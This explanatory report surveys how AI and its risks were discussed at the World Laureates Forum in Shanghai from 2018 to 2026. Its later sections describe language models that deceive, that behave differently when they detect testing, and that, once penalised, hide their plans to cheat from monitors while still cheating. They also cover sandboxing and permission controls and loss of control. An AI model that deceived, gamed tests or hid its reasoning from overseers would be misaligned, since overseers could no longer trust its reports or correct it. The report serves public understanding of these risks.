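# AI risk at the World Laureates Forum in Shanghai: sessions, speakers and statements

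## The forum, its organisers and its first AI sessions

The World Laureates Forum is a yearly meeting in Shanghai of scientists who have won a Nobel Prize, a Turing Award (the highest honour in computing), a Fields Medal in mathematics or a comparable prize. These laureates share the programme with Chinese academicians, younger researchers, officials and company heads. The forum first met from 29 to 31 October 2018, beside Dishui Lake in the Lingang area of Shanghai, with 26 Nobel laureates present, according to 科技导报's *世界顶尖科学家论坛在上海举行* (2018). It covers the natural sciences, mathematics and some economics. AI has been on the programme since the first year, for a long time as one research field among many.

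### What happens at the forum

The forum's planners wanted it to promote business as well as discussion. Yan Xubing, an official of the World Laureates Association, said its value lay in bringing leading scientists and their research to the Chinese market. Xing (2018), in *New science forum to strengthen city’s innovation ability*, also reported that a Lingang planner hoped scientists would find business partners there. However, Michael Levitt, a 2013 Nobel laureate in chemistry and one of the forum's founders, told Qian (2018), in *World Laureates Forum Runs in Shanghai*, that the main goal was to let top scientists from different fields get to know each other.

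In 2019 the association's new Shanghai office published a ten-year plan for Lingang that included laboratories, housing for scientists and a permanent site for the forum, according to China Daily's *Laureates, Shanghai team up in plan to open sci-tech center* (2019). The forum was meeting at that site by 2023.

The 2026 edition, from 30 October to 1 November, illustrates the forum's format. 江 (2026), in *七大亮点值得期待，2026世界顶尖科学家论坛即将开幕*, a preview for the newspaper *China Science Daily*, listed a combined opening ceremony and main forum, six parallel sessions, four themed events and a closing ceremony. The opening includes officials' speeches, a prize-giving and a few keynote lectures. The speakers announced for 2026 included Omar Yaghi, a 2025 Nobel laureate in chemistry, the Fields medallist Laurent Lafforgue and Zeng Yuqun, founder of the battery maker CATL. The parallel sessions covered one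 subject each: semiconductors, biomedicine, aerospace information, AI, energy and quantum science. Five universities and a national laboratory ran them with learned societies and companies, and East China Normal University was responsible for the AI session. The themed events were for young researchers, women in science, teenagers and business incubators. The organisers planned to use the closing ceremony to present the meeting's results, open nominations for the next prize and call for a new international organisation.

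Politicians have a prominent part in the forum. Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, spoke at the 2026 opening and promised more AI models built for science, more research agents (AI systems that carry out research tasks) and more automated laboratories. 张 (2026), in *浚智慧之源 汇合作之力 聚创新之势 2026世界顶尖科学家论坛开幕式举行*, summarised the speech for the city's party newspaper, *Jiefang Daily*. In that summary, AI is a means of speeding up discovery. Wan Gang, the forum's Chinese co-chair, asked for governance that keeps pace with new technology as it moves from the laboratory into use, but his reported remark was about frontier technology in general.

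Fewer Nobel laureates attend than used to. McCarthy, in *China’s Nobel ambitions on show as dozens of science laureates meet*, counted 44 at the 2019 forum. There were 61 in 2020 and 68 in 2021, but the forum did not meet fully in person in those years. There were 27 in 2023, and the organisers announced 11 for 2024. By the press conference of October 2026, seven had confirmed, along with three Turing Award winners. Total attendance has held up much better. China Daily's *World Laureates Forum gathers prestigious science award recipients in Shanghai* (2026) reported more than 30 prize winners of all kinds, 23 Chinese academicians, 140 senior scientists and 78 young ones.

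### Who runs it

Three organisations with similar names have been involved in the forum. The World Laureates Association ("the association") is the laureates' own body. Roger Kornberg, who won the 2006 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, founded it in 2017 with six other Nobel laureates and was still its chairman in February 2026. It is based in Hong Kong and was originally called the Global Nobel Prize Scientists Association. Its brochure *Appendix 2 WLA Introduction* (2024) puts its membership at around 200 laureates and describes it as autonomous and led by scientists. In a message in the brochure, Kornberg calls science international and apolitical. The brochure also names Tung Chee-hwa, Hong Kong's first chief executive after the 1997 handover, as the association's chief director, and advertises a letter and a video message from President Xi Jinping to the second and third forums. The autonomy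 the association claims has therefore not meant distance from the Chinese state.

The World Laureates Foundation is a Shanghai charity set up to finance the association's activities. Kornberg and a vice mayor of Shanghai inaugurated it in October 2020. Its money came from Chinese business. In April 2021 Xu Hang, co-founder of the medical equipment maker Mindray, and the Parkland Foundation together gave it 1 billion yuan. The investment firm HongShan added 500 million yuan later that year to endow a science prize. Wu Xiaohua now chairs the World Laureates Foundation and presented the 2026 forum to the press.

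The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) is the national umbrella body of China's scientific societies and works under the leadership of the Communist Party. It hosted the 2026 forum jointly with the charitable foundations of Parkland and HongShan. Wan Gang, a former president of CAST, was the forum's Chinese chair that year, and Randy Schekman, who won the 2013 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine, was its foreign chair.

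That arrangement developed in stages. Shanghai's municipal government hosted the first forum, and the association was one of several co-organisers, according to Xu (2018), in *Lingang, Shanghai to build a "scientific valley" for world's top scientists*. For 2019, the World Laureates Association's event page, *The 2nd World Laureates Forum*, listed the city government as organiser, the association as initiator and CAST as "instructor", presumably a literal translation of the Chinese term for a guiding body. The association and CAST were joint hosts in 2021, according to GlobeNewswire's *Scientists urge more global cooperation at the 4th World Laureates Forum (WLF)* (2021), and again in 2023, with Parkland as co-host, according to GlobeNewswire's *The 6th WLA Forum Will Embark on New Journey in Shanghai* (2023). In 2024 the association was the only host and Parkland remained co-host. The notice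 on the district's website, Lingang's *2024 WLA Forum to be held on Oct 25-27*, did not list CAST.

A year later, by contrast, China Daily's *2025 World Laureates Forum to convene in Shanghai* (2025) named CAST as host and did not mention the association among the organisers. China Daily's *World Laureates Forum awards intl scientific excellence in Shanghai* (2025) reported that three scientists received the prize in October 2025, when it was still called the World Laureates Association Prize. By October 2026 its English name had become the World Laureates Foundation Prize.

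So the association stopped appearing as host between the 2024 and 2025 forums. The announcements give no reason and mention no quarrel. The people involved also overlap a good deal. Schekman and Levitt were both vice-chairs of the association in its 2024 brochure, and both attended the 2026 opening in Shanghai. The 2026 co-hosts bear the names of the foundation's two big donors of 2021.

The association also held the World Laureates Summit in Dubai from 1 to 3 February 2026, alongside the World Governments Summit. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster's international channel, reported that about 40 Nobel laureates and six Turing Award winners attended, many more than the Shanghai forum drew that autumn. AI was a main subject, and the laureates mostly debated what it is good for. Kornberg said that existing knowledge constrains AI systems, while breakthroughs often need ideas from outside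 it. John Hopcroft, a 1986 Turing Award winner, thought AI's real value lay in fields such as medicine and agriculture rather than in discovery. In *AI takes spotlight as world laureates gather in Dubai*, Cui (2026) reported a similar disagreement. The physicist Duncan Haldane said that the language models of the time only repeated published research, while the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie expected AI to do so many necessary things that people would be "stuck with it". Unemployment is the only social danger mentioned in these reports, and Christopher Pissarides, a 2010 Nobel laureate in economics, argued against worrying too much about it.

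### AI on the programme, 2018 to 2023

There is little record of what laureates said in Shanghai. It consists mostly of reports in Chinese state and city media, such as *China Daily*, CGTN, *Shanghai Daily* and Yicai, and of the organisers' press releases. Full transcripts are rare. Reporters covering a three-day meeting with dozens of speakers quote only a sentence or two from each, and a newspaper that belongs to the host city has little reason to look for disagreement. McCarthy's article for the *South China Morning Post* in Hong Kong, which called the 2019 forum government-sponsored, is one of the few reports from other sources. The association's brochure also mentions yearly think-tank reports on the forum, so fuller accounts of some sessions may exist. The lack of a reported remark about AI risk is therefore weak evidence that nobody made one, particularly in the years when the press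 hardly covered the AI session.

In 2018 AI and brain science shared one of the forum's four themed sessions. The reports do not name its speakers. At the close Levitt spoke for more than 30 scientists, who had agreed on the importance of basic research, international collaboration and support for young scientists, according to Shanghai Daily's *Completing the last mile between innovation and industrialization*. That article mentions AI only in a list of research topics, and there is no record of anyone discussing AI risk at the first forum.

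AI got its own session in 2019, the "Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Summit". The World Laureates Association's programme listed eight laureates for it. Levitt and Arieh Warshel were Nobel laureates in chemistry. Leslie Valiant, Martin Hellman and Joseph Sifakis had won the Turing Award, and Caucher Birkar, Timothy Gowers and Alessio Figalli the Fields Medal. Valiant had helped to found the mathematical theory of machine learning. The topics were computational learning, chemistry and medical data, blockchain, and the security of 5G mobile networks. The closest topic to AI safety (the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm) was "model detection technology". This was probably a mistranslation of model checking, a way of proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, for which Sifakis had shared the 2007 Turing Award. The programme applied it to 5G protocols, not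 to AI.

Automation came up that year because *Shanghai Daily* asked Pissarides whether the worries about it were justified. A report published the year before had forecast that AI would replace 40 to 50 million full-time jobs in China within 15 years. Pissarides replied that farming had employed 65 percent of China's population before the economic reforms, and that nobody now calls the loss of those jobs a bad thing, because better ones took their place. In *Scientists soothe technology fears*, Yao also quoted David Zilberman, an agricultural economist and Wolf Prize winner, who agreed that innovation leaves people better off on average but wanted governments to make the adjustment "as painless as possible".

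Pissarides's comparison is a fair reply to the fear that work will run out. It is a weaker reply to a worker who loses a job in the meantime, the case Zilberman had in mind, and it depends on AI leaving people new work to move into, as earlier machines did. Neither man was speaking about AI that people misuse or fail to control. On the last day, each laureate had three minutes at the "Mobius Forum" to say what concerned them most. In *Forum scientists positive technology will strengthen not weaken society*, Yao listed the topics as Alzheimer's disease, immortality, life on other planets, climate change and gene editing.

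There is no known record of any discussion of AI risk at the forum in the next three years. The 2020 forum had over 70 themed meetings, and the public could watch most of the event by live stream, according to Yicai Global's *[In Photos] World Science Laureates Forum Kicks Off in Shanghai*. The theme in 2021 was open science, and Hopcroft, the computer scientist on the opening programme, kept to it. *Nobel Prize, Turing Award Winners Address World Laureates Forum in Shanghai* (Zhang, Wu and Ren, 2021) gave his subject as communication and talent. AI research was more prominent in 2022, when Michael I. Jordan of Berkeley won the first WLA Prize in computer science or mathematics for his work on the foundations of machine learning. The organisers' announcement, World Laureates Association's *5th World Laureates Forum opens with the inaugural WLA Prize award ceremony* (2022), quoted him as saying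 that a Berkeley prize winner can expect a hundred emails of congratulation.

There may well have been more. The association's brochure describes an "Intelligent Science Forum" that has run since 2019 and covers the ethics of the field, among other topics. The description is publicity and gives no names or specific dates. It suggests that the organisers considered ethics a proper subject for the AI session, but it is not evidence of what any laureate said there.

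The 2023 forum is the most frustrating gap in the record, because speakers relevant to AI risk attended. Hellman, who invented public-key cryptography with Diffie, the basis of secure communication online, gave one of the opening keynotes on 6 November, and the Intelligent Science Forum met the next day. Yicai Global's *The 6th WLA Forum Kicks Off in Shanghai Today* described the keynotes only collectively, as talks on the opportunities and challenges in the development of science, and gave only the date of the AI session. Thomas Sargent, a 2011 Nobel laureate in economics, later thanked the organisers for a session called "AI for Good", where he said he had learned new things for his own research, but he did not say what they were. Hellman returned in October 2024, when the AI session was about AI governance, and China Daily's *Developing global AI governance framework highlighted at WLA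 forum* (2024) covered the discussion.

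## The 2024 session on a global framework for AI governance

The forum's AI session, "Developing an AI Governance Framework for Sustainable Human Development", met on the morning of 26 October 2024. It is the forum's first session known to have been entirely about AI governance (the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that direct and restrain AI). The seats filled almost at once, and the spare ones within a minute or two, according to 郜 (2024), *制定科学的AI治理框架势在必行*, a report for Shanghai's *Xinmin Evening News*. The organisers wanted the speakers to work out a global regulatory system that was fit for purpose and applied across borders and cultures, and to produce a concrete initiative to submit to the international community. The closing press release, World Laureates Association's *The 2024 WLA Forum concludes in Shanghai* (2024), does not mention an initiative.

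Most of what is known about the session comes from two newspaper reports. 郜 wrote for the same day's paper and covered only the opening speeches and one talk. China Daily also covered the roundtable, but attributed its conclusions to "scientists" in general and mentioned Nobel laureates among the speakers without naming any. Together, the two reports name five participants, and no full list of the panel is known.

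| Participant | Post | Prize | Part in the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong Ke | Executive dean of the Chinese Institute of New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategies | None mentioned | Opened the session |
| E Weinan | Head of a Beijing institute for the use of AI in science; member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | None mentioned | Gave opening remarks |
| Jon Kleinberg | Professor of computer science and information science at Cornell University | World Laureates Association Prize, 2024 | Spoke on shared algorithms and bias |
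| Joseph Sifakis | Founder of the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble | Turing Award, 2007 | Spoke on trustworthiness |
| Martin Hellman | Cryptographer | Turing Award, 2015 | Attended; his argument is unknown |

### The case for a single framework

Gong and E both began with that month's Nobel Prizes. The physics prize had gone to two pioneers of machine learning, and the chemistry prize partly to the makers of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Gong said the physics prize showed science making AI and the chemistry prize showed AI making science. E's reported remarks at the forum covered only AI's benefits. He called AI an indispensable research tool and said AlphaFold had solved basic problems that had troubled biologists for years, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Meeting Challenges, Guiding AI for Good* (2024).

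Gong then cited a news story from a few days before about a 14-year-old American boy who had died by suicide after becoming attached to an AI chatbot. His mother held the company behind the chatbot responsible. Gong said the case showed why a scientific framework for AI governance was important.

The case is a strong argument for regulating chatbots that children use, but a weaker one for a global framework. The mother was accusing one company, and a national court or regulator could respond with damages, age limits, or a duty to step in when a user talks about self-harm. International rules would help most where a company serves children in countries with weak laws. In the reports, Gong neither makes that argument nor proposes any of those measures.

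His main argument was that governments, international organisations and conferences had already published hundreds of governance frameworks and declarations, but these were "fragmented" and hard to coordinate or carry out. He concluded that the world urgently needed a common framework. The diagnosis is fair, but it also applies to the session's own plan. If hundreds of texts have had little effect because nobody is responsible for carrying them out, another will have no more effect unless it makes somebody responsible for carrying it out.

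Gong said that AI's threats came along with its opportunities, and that its development needed three "companions": safety, reliability and trustworthiness. CGTN's *AI's double-edged sword in workplace* (2024) also reported this phrase. The phrase implies that development will go ahead, and it does not specify what should happen when a system is useful but not safe.

### Kleinberg on shared algorithms

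Kleinberg had received his prize the day before, partly for his work on algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated decisions treat people justly. In his talk, "Daily Life in an Algorithmic World", he warned about bias and what he called monoculture, the farming term for growing a single crop over a wide area. He said that someone who applies to 12 companies expects 12 separate judgements, but may get only one if all the companies use the same algorithm to read applications.

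Suppose that 12 companies each judge applicants independently and wrongly reject a suitable one half the time. The chance that all 12 reject her is one half to the 12th power, or 1 in 4,096. Now suppose that they all switch to the same algorithm, which wrongly rejects only one suitable applicant in five. Each company makes fewer mistakes, but the chance that all of them reject her rises to 1 in 5.

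So each company can have a good reason to use the algorithm even if the result for society is worse, which was Kleinberg's point. The contrast is smaller in practice than in these numbers, because human recruiters often share the same prejudices, so their judgements are not really independent.

He thought developers should deal with these problems mostly through better design, before an algorithm goes into use, because it is difficult to repair afterwards. He told the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Daily* (*“最强大脑”眼中的今日科学与明日世界*, 2024) that designers should consider the algorithm's goal, data and training method together, and should check fairness by several measures instead of looking for a single definition. He accepted that monitoring and later correction would still be necessary. He also said that how to use algorithms for social ends would always be a matter for discussion between designers,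 policymakers and the public.

Five days before the session, Kleinberg had also lectured at Fudan University in Shanghai, where he asked designers, users and researchers to preserve some diversity in the tools they use, according to Fudan University's *Which jobs are safe from AI replacement?* (2024). That would reduce the danger of monoculture, but an employer has little reason to choose a less accurate tool just to be different. Kleinberg did not call for regulation in his reported remarks, but a regulator would probably have to intervene, for example by limiting how much of a labour market one screening tool may cover or by giving rejected applicants a second, independent assessment.

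Press accounts differ on how he thought bias originates, though both trace it ultimately to people. *Wenhui Daily* reported him as saying that algorithms are biased from birth, and CGTN that they may have no inherent bias but pick it up from their data.

### Sifakis on trust

Sifakis raised a more basic difficulty. China Daily reported only that he thought AI systems were hard to make trustworthy because people cannot explain how the systems work and because the systems depend on sensory data. *Turing Award Laureate* (Wu, 2025) reports a fuller explanation he gave a year later at a sustainability conference in Shanghai.

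That explanation concerned model checking, the method of proof behind his Turing Award. Engineers describe a system mathematically, as a set of states and the possible moves between them. They then write down a rule the system must always follow, such as keeping a train's doors closed while the train is moving. A program searches the states the system can reach for one that breaks the rule. If it finds none, the engineers have proved that the rule holds.

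With AI, this fails at the first step. Engineers train a neural network on examples instead of writing out its behaviour, and Sifakis said that "we cannot extract mathematical models" from such systems. The second step is also a problem, because rules like "never harm humans" or "maintain fairness" have no exact mathematical form. Sensory data adds another difficulty. Sifakis studies self-driving cars, among other systems. These cars act on what their cameras see, and nobody can list every possible street scene in advance.

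This is a problem for regulators, who cannot sensibly require a proof that developers have no way to produce. They can require tests, which reveal faults but cannot show that none remain. The problem also limits Kleinberg's approach. A company can usefully measure how its algorithm has treated past applicants and correct what it finds, but it would not have the guarantee about future applicants that an engineer gets from model checking. There is no report of the two men discussing this.

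Sifakis still saw a need for rules. In a separate interview with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which SUSTech published as *Turing Award Winner Joseph Sifakis*, he said that "we should set the rules of the game" and that the lack of agreed standards for controlling risk was an obstacle to AI's benefits.

### The roundtable and its proposals

The biggest gap in the reports is what Hellman said. Two days before the session, he visited Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance in Beijing. According to I-AIIG (2024), the institute's own account, he argued there that new technology spreads quickly across borders, so a country can be truly secure only through wide international cooperation. He applied this to AI and especially to cybersecurity. He may well have said something similar in Shanghai, and it would have supported Gong's case better than the chatbot story did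 because cyberattacks, unlike court rulings, can cross borders.

Participants in the roundtable discussed how to oversee and evaluate AI, and called for a comprehensive system to regulate security, data use and algorithm design. They wanted developers to reduce racial, gender and age bias, and poorer countries and regions to share in AI's benefits.

These proposals were general principles. An enforceable rule would need at least a body to apply it, a threshold for when it applies and a duty that someone could breach. Neither a body nor a threshold appears in the reports. Fairness comes closest to a duty, because the participants named the groups they wanted to protect and Kleinberg had suggested how to measure the results. But there is no report of anyone saying how large a difference between groups would be unacceptable, or what would happen to a company that exceeded that limit.

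The reporting may be part of the explanation, since a short news article is likely to drop the details of a proposal first. Still, greater precision was possible at the time. Seven weeks earlier, the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao had joined a meeting in Venice on how to enforce "red lines" for AI development, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers' announcement. The only harms mentioned in the accounts of the Shanghai session are bias, unequal access, untrustworthy systems and the death of one boy. Catastrophic misuse and humans losing control of AI do not appear.

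### Gong's position in 2026

In July 2026, at an event during Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Gong presented China's proposal for a system of AI governance centred on the United Nations. 吕 (2026), in *学者论道AI浪潮*, reported his three reasons: the UN is the only body that can bring together all 193 member states, it has specialised agencies for areas such as telecommunications and labour, and it has set up an independent scientific panel on AI. These are good reasons to negotiate at the UN, but they do not show that it could inspect an AI company or make one comply.

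He also spoke about danger more directly than he is known to have done in 2024. He warned that as AI systems move from answering questions into factories and daily life, they might now do wrong things, which is worse than saying them. He said people must get better at controlling AI as it becomes more powerful, and called this the greatest challenge in AI's development.

His emphasis was different in October. Caixin's *对话龚克：AI发展必须与安全统一，不发展才是最大的不安全* (2026) is an interview published two days before that year's forum opened. Its headline summarizes his position that AI's development and safety must go together, and that failing to develop AI is the greatest danger. Gong argued that people should not wait for absolute safety before moving forward. He preferred "agile governance", which generally means rules that officials can revise quickly. He also wanted ethical principles built into engineering,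 and systems monitored throughout their lives.

This is less of a reversal than it first appears. Gong already assumed in 2024 that AI would go ahead, with safety alongside it. In a June 2026 article for Caixin, *绿色智能经济* (Gong, 2026), he wrote that the goal was lasting human development, not developing AI. Both views are compatible if AI is seen as a means that humanity cannot do without. The mistake he warned against did change, from governance too scattered to work in 2024 to excessive caution in October 2026.

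Gong's later claim that a lack of development is the greatest danger is harder to defend. It requires comparing the harm from delay with the harm from a serious accident or attack, and the result depends heavily on which systems are delayed and for how long. Few people ask for absolute safety. Caixin introduced the interview with an open letter of 13 October from about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio. The letter called for an international body to coordinate security standards and incident reports for advanced AI capable of cyberattacks. A government could agree to this and keep developing AI, so Gong's objection to standing still does not rebut the proposal.

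### AI in the opening speeches

AI had also come up at the opening ceremony on 25 October 2024, mainly in Christopher Pissarides's keynote, "AI at Work". Five years earlier he had given *Shanghai Daily* a reassuring comparison between automation and the decline of farming. This time he was more worried. He said that many of the choices in AI development were not on the right track for improving human well-being, and that generative AI could threaten professional jobs.

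Pissarides expected the tasks within a job to change more often than people changed jobs, and he did not predict mass unemployment. Research on Britain had found that the skills employers wanted changed little between 2016 and 2022, and communication still came first. This is weak evidence about generative AI because ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022. Pissarides said that companies' use of AI was still very limited and consisted mainly of image recognition and monitoring. He feared that it could set workers against machines and make their working lives worse.

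In his most specific forecast, he warned that AI might reduce the number of junior and middle-level jobs, *Wenhui Daily* reported. Companies usually fill senior jobs by promoting people from these levels. A law firm that uses AI for its trainees' work, for instance, saves money now but may have no experienced lawyers to promote in ten years. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) later found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen, relative to other workers, in the occupations most exposed to AI. This fits his warning about junior jobs, though economists still disagree about how much of the fall AI caused.

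Pissarides proposed more targeted education and training. He also advised workers to think about the skills they would need for their eventual job, instead of relying on step-by-step promotion. This may help an individual, but it does not create junior posts. He said technology should improve employees' welfare as well as productivity, but he is not reported to have suggested how to make employers ensure this.

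Michael I. Jordan, who had won the association's prize in 2022, made a different criticism that day. He said that AI systems "are not really able to do the truth" and do not think critically on their own, according to Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Michael I. Jordan*. He was criticising the systems of 2024, for their reliability more than for any danger to society.

David Gross, who won the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics, spoke about threats from technology in general. He had asked many scientists to name the greatest threat in the world, and the most common answer was global warming. He said that science was neutral and people could use it for good or evil, but that its development sometimes brought unexpected dangers. He asked scientists to cooperate across the world and younger ones to take responsibility. Science and Technology Daily included these remarks in an article about AI, but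 the dangers it quoted him as naming were global warming and regional disputes, not AI.

His view that science is neutral also fits poorly with what Kleinberg said about algorithms. If 12 companies buy the same hiring tool, they may all use it honestly and still reject the same suitable applicant. The harm comes from the tool's design and from how many companies have adopted it, not from anyone putting it to an evil use.

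## What laureates said about AI safety in 2025 and 2026

The computer scientist Andrew Yao spoke about AI and security at the forum's opening on 25 October 2025. He won the 2000 Turing Award for his work on the theory of computation, and some of his best-known ideas are in cryptography. City News Service's *Science Begins with Curiosity* (2025) is the fullest known account of the speech, but it is only five sentences long on the subject, so readers have to infer some of the reasoning between his points.

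### Yao's argument

Yao said that advances in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing were changing how people think about security. His biological example was DNA synthesis, the manufacture of DNA from a written sequence, which has become so easy that laboratories can build viruses from scratch. He called stronger biosecurity rules urgent. Restricting access to virus samples does little good if someone can order the DNA to build a virus. New rules would have to reach the companies that sell DNA, for example by making them check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. In the reported remarks, Yao did not propose a specific rule or say that AI made this danger worse.

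He also said that large language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to produce and act on language, sometimes behave deceptively or unpredictably. For this reason, he treated AI safety as part of cybersecurity. He expected digital security to depend on cooperation between disciplines and on "verifiable algorithms", which can confirm a result without exposing private data. Quantum communication might also offer new ways to verify a person's identity and location online.

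An interview Yao gave three months earlier, in July 2025, helps to explain why deception worried him. He said that AI, unlike traditional algorithm design, lacks theoretical guarantees (Jin, 2025, *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). The designer of a sorting program can prove that it will put every possible list in order. A cryptographer can usually prove only that anyone who breaks the code could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be very hard. Nobody has either kind of proof for a language model's behaviour, which was also Joseph Sifakis's complaint about AI systems.

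### What cybersecurity offers against a deceptive model

Yao's inference is good up to a point. Security engineers assume that some part of a system may be hostile. A bank, for example, limits the accounts its clerks can open, keeps a log they cannot edit, and requires a second signature for large payments, rather than relying on their word that they are honest. A company can likewise run a language model in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), give it only the passwords its task requires, and have a person approve anything irreversible. These controls work whatever the reason for the model's bad behaviour, so nobody has to settle whether it "intends" to deceive.

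However, deception and unpredictability are different faults. If a model fails at random in one task out of 100, an inspector who checks 300 tasks has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If the model misbehaves just as often, but only when it detects that nobody is checking, the inspector will find nothing and may conclude that the model is safe.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) found that it had become more common for models to tell tests apart from real use. Developers could therefore miss dangerous abilities before they release a model.

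A programmer can usually repair an ordinary security hole by changing the faulty code, but correcting a model can make the problem worse. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still often cheated but no longer wrote down that it meant to.

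Yao's verifiable algorithms have a narrower use than their name suggests. His description fits zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, a hospital might buy diagnoses from a company that keeps its AI model secret. The company first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model. With each diagnosis, it sends a proof that the fingerprinted model produced that answer from the patient's scan. The hospital can check the proof without seeing the model, so it knows that the company has not substituted a cheaper one. It still does not know whether the diagnosis is right, and a deceptive model would pass the same check.

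Another limit is the access that models need. A model that writes a company's software needs permission to change it, so it could insert a flaw without breaking into anything. Tighter permissions reduce the possible damage but also make the model less useful. Some of the harms that speakers raised in 2024, such as the monoculture in hiring that Kleinberg described, involve no attacker.

Two Chinese scientists addressed these limits in July 2026 at a different Shanghai meeting, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. 龙 and 王 (2026) reported in *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线* that Gao Xinbo, the president of Xidian University, thought guardrails added from outside had already stopped working. He said that a system that can reason, plan and use tools can find the gaps in its protection and deceive strategically. Xiong Hui of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) distinguished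 being afraid to do harm, which comes from law and punishment, from being unable to do it, which comes from constraints within the algorithm, and not wanting to, which comes from alignment with human values. He said that most current work was still on the first.

Gao goes too far if he means that external controls are useless, since a model is less able to empty a bank account without the password. But Xiong's list shows that Yao's classification leaves out a part of AI safety, namely what a system's training has led it to pursue. Cybersecurity is mainly about what a system can do, and security engineers have no established method for finding out what it pursues.

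### The AI session of 2026

The forum's AI session, "The Next Ten Years: The Development and Governance of AI", took place on 30 October 2026, the day before the opening ceremony. Yang Yanqin of East China Normal University presented the agenda at a press conference eight days earlier, according to Yicai's *从芯片到AI、从脑疾病到空天信息* (2026). The session covered most of that agenda in some form.

| Announced subject | What the press reported |
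|---|---|
| Reliability and safety | The main subject, with remarks from most of the speakers |
| Humanoid robots | A talk on robots in the home, and a white paper on their safety and privacy |
| Ethics | A proposal to build an ethics review into every large model |
| Data security | A mention in a list of dangers; privacy in the robot white paper |
| The gap in access to AI | A mention in the same list |
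| Cross-border risks | A call for international regulation, and a warning about racing |

The laureates' statements changed mainly in emphasis. The press reports cover errors and misuse in some detail, but they name bias, hallucination (false statements that a model makes confidently) and unequal access only in lists of dangers. None of them describes a proposal for giving poorer countries more AI.

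Martin Hellman and Jack Dongarra, two of the three Turing Award winners announced for the forum, spoke in this session, according to 程 (2026), in *AI顶尖大脑们在上海滴水湖交锋“下一个十年”*, a report for the news site Jiemian. Dongarra spoke about computing and warned that a machine's peak speed is a poor guide to its performance on real work, because moving data also takes time and energy. At the 2025 opening he had likewise talked about supercomputers and not about safety. The press accounts of the AI session do not mention the third winner, Yao. 江 had listed him among the scientists who would announce or present the prizes at the opening ceremony.

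The other laureates were the mathematicians Noga Alon of Princeton, a 2024 Wolf Prize winner, and Yurii Nesterov, who won the association's prize in 2023. Two Chinese computer scientists, He Jifeng and Chen Yunji, also had prominent roles.

### Loss of control

In 2026, speakers discussed loss of human control over AI, and even human extinction. *AI失控会导致人类灭亡吗？* (李, 2026), a report for *Wenhui Daily*, took its headline from the question of whether out-of-control AI could wipe out humanity.

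Several outlets covered Hellman's remarks this time, whereas his 2024 remarks had gone unreported. He called AI, nuclear weapons and climate change symptoms of one deeper problem: technology has given people almost godlike power, but they still behave like irresponsible adolescents. He compared humanity to a 16-year-old with a new driving licence and a high-performance sports car. In his view, AI was spreading the risk of losing control to more fields. He cited press reports that AI can easily teach people to plan violent attacks or modify dangerous pathogens, and that drones guided entirely by AI have already caused casualties. He also presented both sides of the American debate over whether AI threatens human survival.

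The first two examples are misuse, in which a person is in control and wants to do harm. The drones are closer to loss of control, but they still attack on behalf of whoever launched them. None of the three involves a system that resists correction by its operators. The distinction matters for policy because locks and penalties aimed at criminals will not help if the system itself is the problem.

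Hellman called for a cooperative world order. He said that military and economic pressure was speeding up AI while hostility between countries made it harder to deal with the risks together. He warned that without regulation and guardrails that cross borders, humanity faced common ruin. He offered his own marriage as a model of how to begin. He said that he and his wife had come close to divorce but had not quarrelled for more than 20 years, and that peace, like repairing a marriage, could not be achieved overnight.

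There is some historical support for this. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed limits on nuclear weapons while they were still enemies, so governments need not wait until they trust each other. Hellman was too optimistic, though, when he said the right world order would solve all these challenges, because countries at peace could still build an AI system that none of them knew how to control.

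Alon addressed that technical problem, saying that developers can adjust a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but that nobody really understands why it reaches a particular decision. He also wanted countries and companies to give up destructive competition because racing creates dangers of its own. For example, if one of two companies with similarly good models spends six months studying its model's behaviour before release, the other may take its customers. Both might prefer that everybody test for six months, but neither can safely be the only one to do it. Cooperation would therefore also help with the technical problem, by giving developers time to understand their models. The reports do not cover how Alon would get rivals to cooperate.

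Chen, deputy director of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, expected AI to improve itself within ten years. AI would design better AI chips, which would run stronger AI, which would design better chips again, and progress could become faster than people can imagine. He presented this mainly as a breakthrough to look forward to, but many safety researchers regard it as a likely route to loss of control. As the cycle speeds up, people would have less time to examine each new system before it helps to build the next one.

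As a safeguard, he proposed that every large model carry its own ethics review, and he wanted this to become a global consensus. This is a weak safeguard against the danger Yao described. If a model is deceptive, its built-in reviewer may be deceptive too, and a model that improves itself might also change the reviewer. An independent review, by people or by a separately trained system, would be safer.

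The speakers raised loss of control, but the responses they proposed were mostly general calls for cooperation. The reports mention no proposals for a test of whether a model would resist shutdown, or for a level of ability at which development should stop. Yao had signed statements on loss of control at other meetings, and he raised it himself in the July 2025 interview, saying that several experts feared people would find it difficult to control an AI smarter than themselves. The account of his forum speech that October does not mention this concern.

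### Nearer harms and how to check for them

Chen argued in the session that language models can never be fully accurate because they predict the next piece of text from statistical patterns. He put their accuracy at 99 percent, presumably as an illustration, and said the remaining 1 percent was enough to cause damage. Errors can add up quickly when a model works alone. If a task takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole task without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time.

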